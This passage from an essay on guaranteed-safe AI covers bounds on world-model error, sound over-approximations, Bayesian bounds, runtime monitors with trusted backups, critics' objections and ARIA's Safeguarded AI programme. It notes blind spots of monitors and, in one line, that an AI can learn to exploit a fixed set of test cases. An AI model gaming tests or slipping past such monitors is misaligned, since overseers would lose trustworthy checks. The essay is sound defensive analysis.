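### The gap between model and world

The proposal includes a simple calculation for model error. Suppose the world model has a chance of at most w of being wrong at each of T steps. A plan that is certain to be safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

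(1 − w)^T.

With w at one in a million and 10,000 steps, this is 99.0%. No number of simulated runs can reduce the other 1%, as with Bishop and colleagues' doubt about a worthless test. Reducing it to 10^-6 would require a w of 10^-10. By the rule of three, showing this by observation would take about 30 billion real steps without an error, and someone would have to recognise every error that occurred.

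Ammann's main answer is that a world model can be right without being exact. For example, it might allow any temperature below 50 degrees rather than predict a single value. If everything that can happen in reality is also possible in the model, a proof that covers all the model's possibilities also holds for the real system. She calls such a model a sound over-approximation. A sampled bound also holds for the real system if the simulated model is provably at least as prone to failure.

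Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot was good enough to beat most human players. But Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound, so the example is better evidence that imperfect models are useful than that sound ones are feasible.

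The world model can also be a weighted collection of candidates. Ammann mentions Yoshua Bengio's idea of AI systems that reason over many hypotheses by approximate Bayesian inference. Bengio and others have proposed using a Bayesian oracle of this kind to bound an agent's harm. The reasoning resembles betting against a candidate value. Let R be the data's prior-weighted average probability across the candidate models, divided by its probability under the true model. The true model's posterior weight is its prior weight divided by R. If the true model generates the data, R behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, so by Ville's inequality the probability that R ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

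With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight always stays above δ times its starting value. A cautious verifier can therefore keep every candidate whose weight meets this condition and use the highest failure probability among them as a bound. This bound accounts for uncertainty about which candidate is true, and it remains valid as data accumulate. However, the list must include the true model, or one at least as prone to failure, from the start. The bound can also stay close to 1 for a long time if the list includes pessimistic models that the data can't yet rule out.

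The proposal's last defence is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a trusted backup system if they disagree. Monitors are good at finding errors in the model's predictions about common events. If the example walk's real chance of an upward step were 0.4 instead of 1/3, a betting test tuned to that error would detect it after about 300 steps on average. Detecting it from failures alone would take far longer, because only about one run in 6,600 would fail. But a monitor can't warn of an error whose first observable effect is the catastrophe.

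Backup systems can also shorten the period that a certificate has to cover. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the main controller will keep the system recoverable for the next few steps, after which the backup can take over. Frequent certificates have to divide δ among them, however, and their failure bounds u add up. If a system needs a new certificate every hour for a year, and δ is 0.05 for the whole year, each certificate for u = 10^-6 requires 12.1 million failure-free runs. The failure probabilities can still total as much as 0.9% over the year.

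### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain bugs, but had no proof that it would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program. Dickson would find claims about rough estimates of failure rates "much more reasonable", but believes that most advocates promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification itself may involve probabilities, so the aim is to bound the failure rate, not to prove it is zero. Dickson answered that even a 1% bound on the chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest when adversaries are trying to produce one.

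That reply holds for a target failure probability of 1%, but targets can be far lower. Adversaries pose a more serious difficulty because their behaviour has no known distribution from which to draw runs.

DNA synthesis was the most disputed case. Dickson doubted that anyone could predict whether a new sequence is harmful without simulating a human body. Ammann responded that it would be enough to check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject any sequence that might let a virus enter. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In Omohundro's much more modest version, a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine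 can't make anything else. This needs no model of the body or sampled bound, but it depends on the board's judgement.

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro generalises this into the principle that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Another commenter objects that although this protects a program from the world, the program can still harm the world. A series of innocent requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere, and nobody can write a specification that excludes unknown effects. Simulation has the same limit, because no run will trigger the bug if the simulated server doesn't contain it.

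Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, also objected that its supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but appeal to the need for guarantees on general AI to argue that it is important. He regards useful sound over-approximations as infeasible, and says that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The point about monitoring is too strong, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions gives a good reason to monitor them. His objection about the choice of domains is harder to answer. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on the actions of particular people. She recommends it for systems that scientists already model well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Sampled bounds would also be most meaningful for those systems.

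### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical effort is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple designed it and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems such as power grids under quantitative guarantees.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's plan to train special AI models and moved the £18 million for it into software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon be able to do the work planned for the special ones. Dalrymple also argued for proofs over tests because an AI can learn to exploit a set of test cases, whereas a program that carries a proof has to be correct in every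 case. This argument applies more to fixed tests than to fresh random runs, though even fresh runs can't rule out a small probability of failure.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application, partly because of that field's urgency, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann still wants specifications that can limit the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A simulator could check such a limit by running the model twice with the same random numbers, once with the AI and once without, and counting the pairs in which only the run with the AI ends in harm. The comparison would depend on the world model being right about both cases.

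But the thesis doesn't list sampled bounds among its examples of certificates. It lists several kinds of mathematical proof, and functions that a neural network learns and a separate program checks. One kind of certificate, the supermartingale, is a function whose average never rises as a run proceeds, like H in the proof about the example walk. Finding one for a complicated system may take a lot of computation, but the resulting bound has no δ. The thesis does include runtime monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

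ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. It expects to fund a few more projects through an open call, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Proofs about code can often cover every permitted input, so they seldom need a distribution over inputs or a sampled bound.
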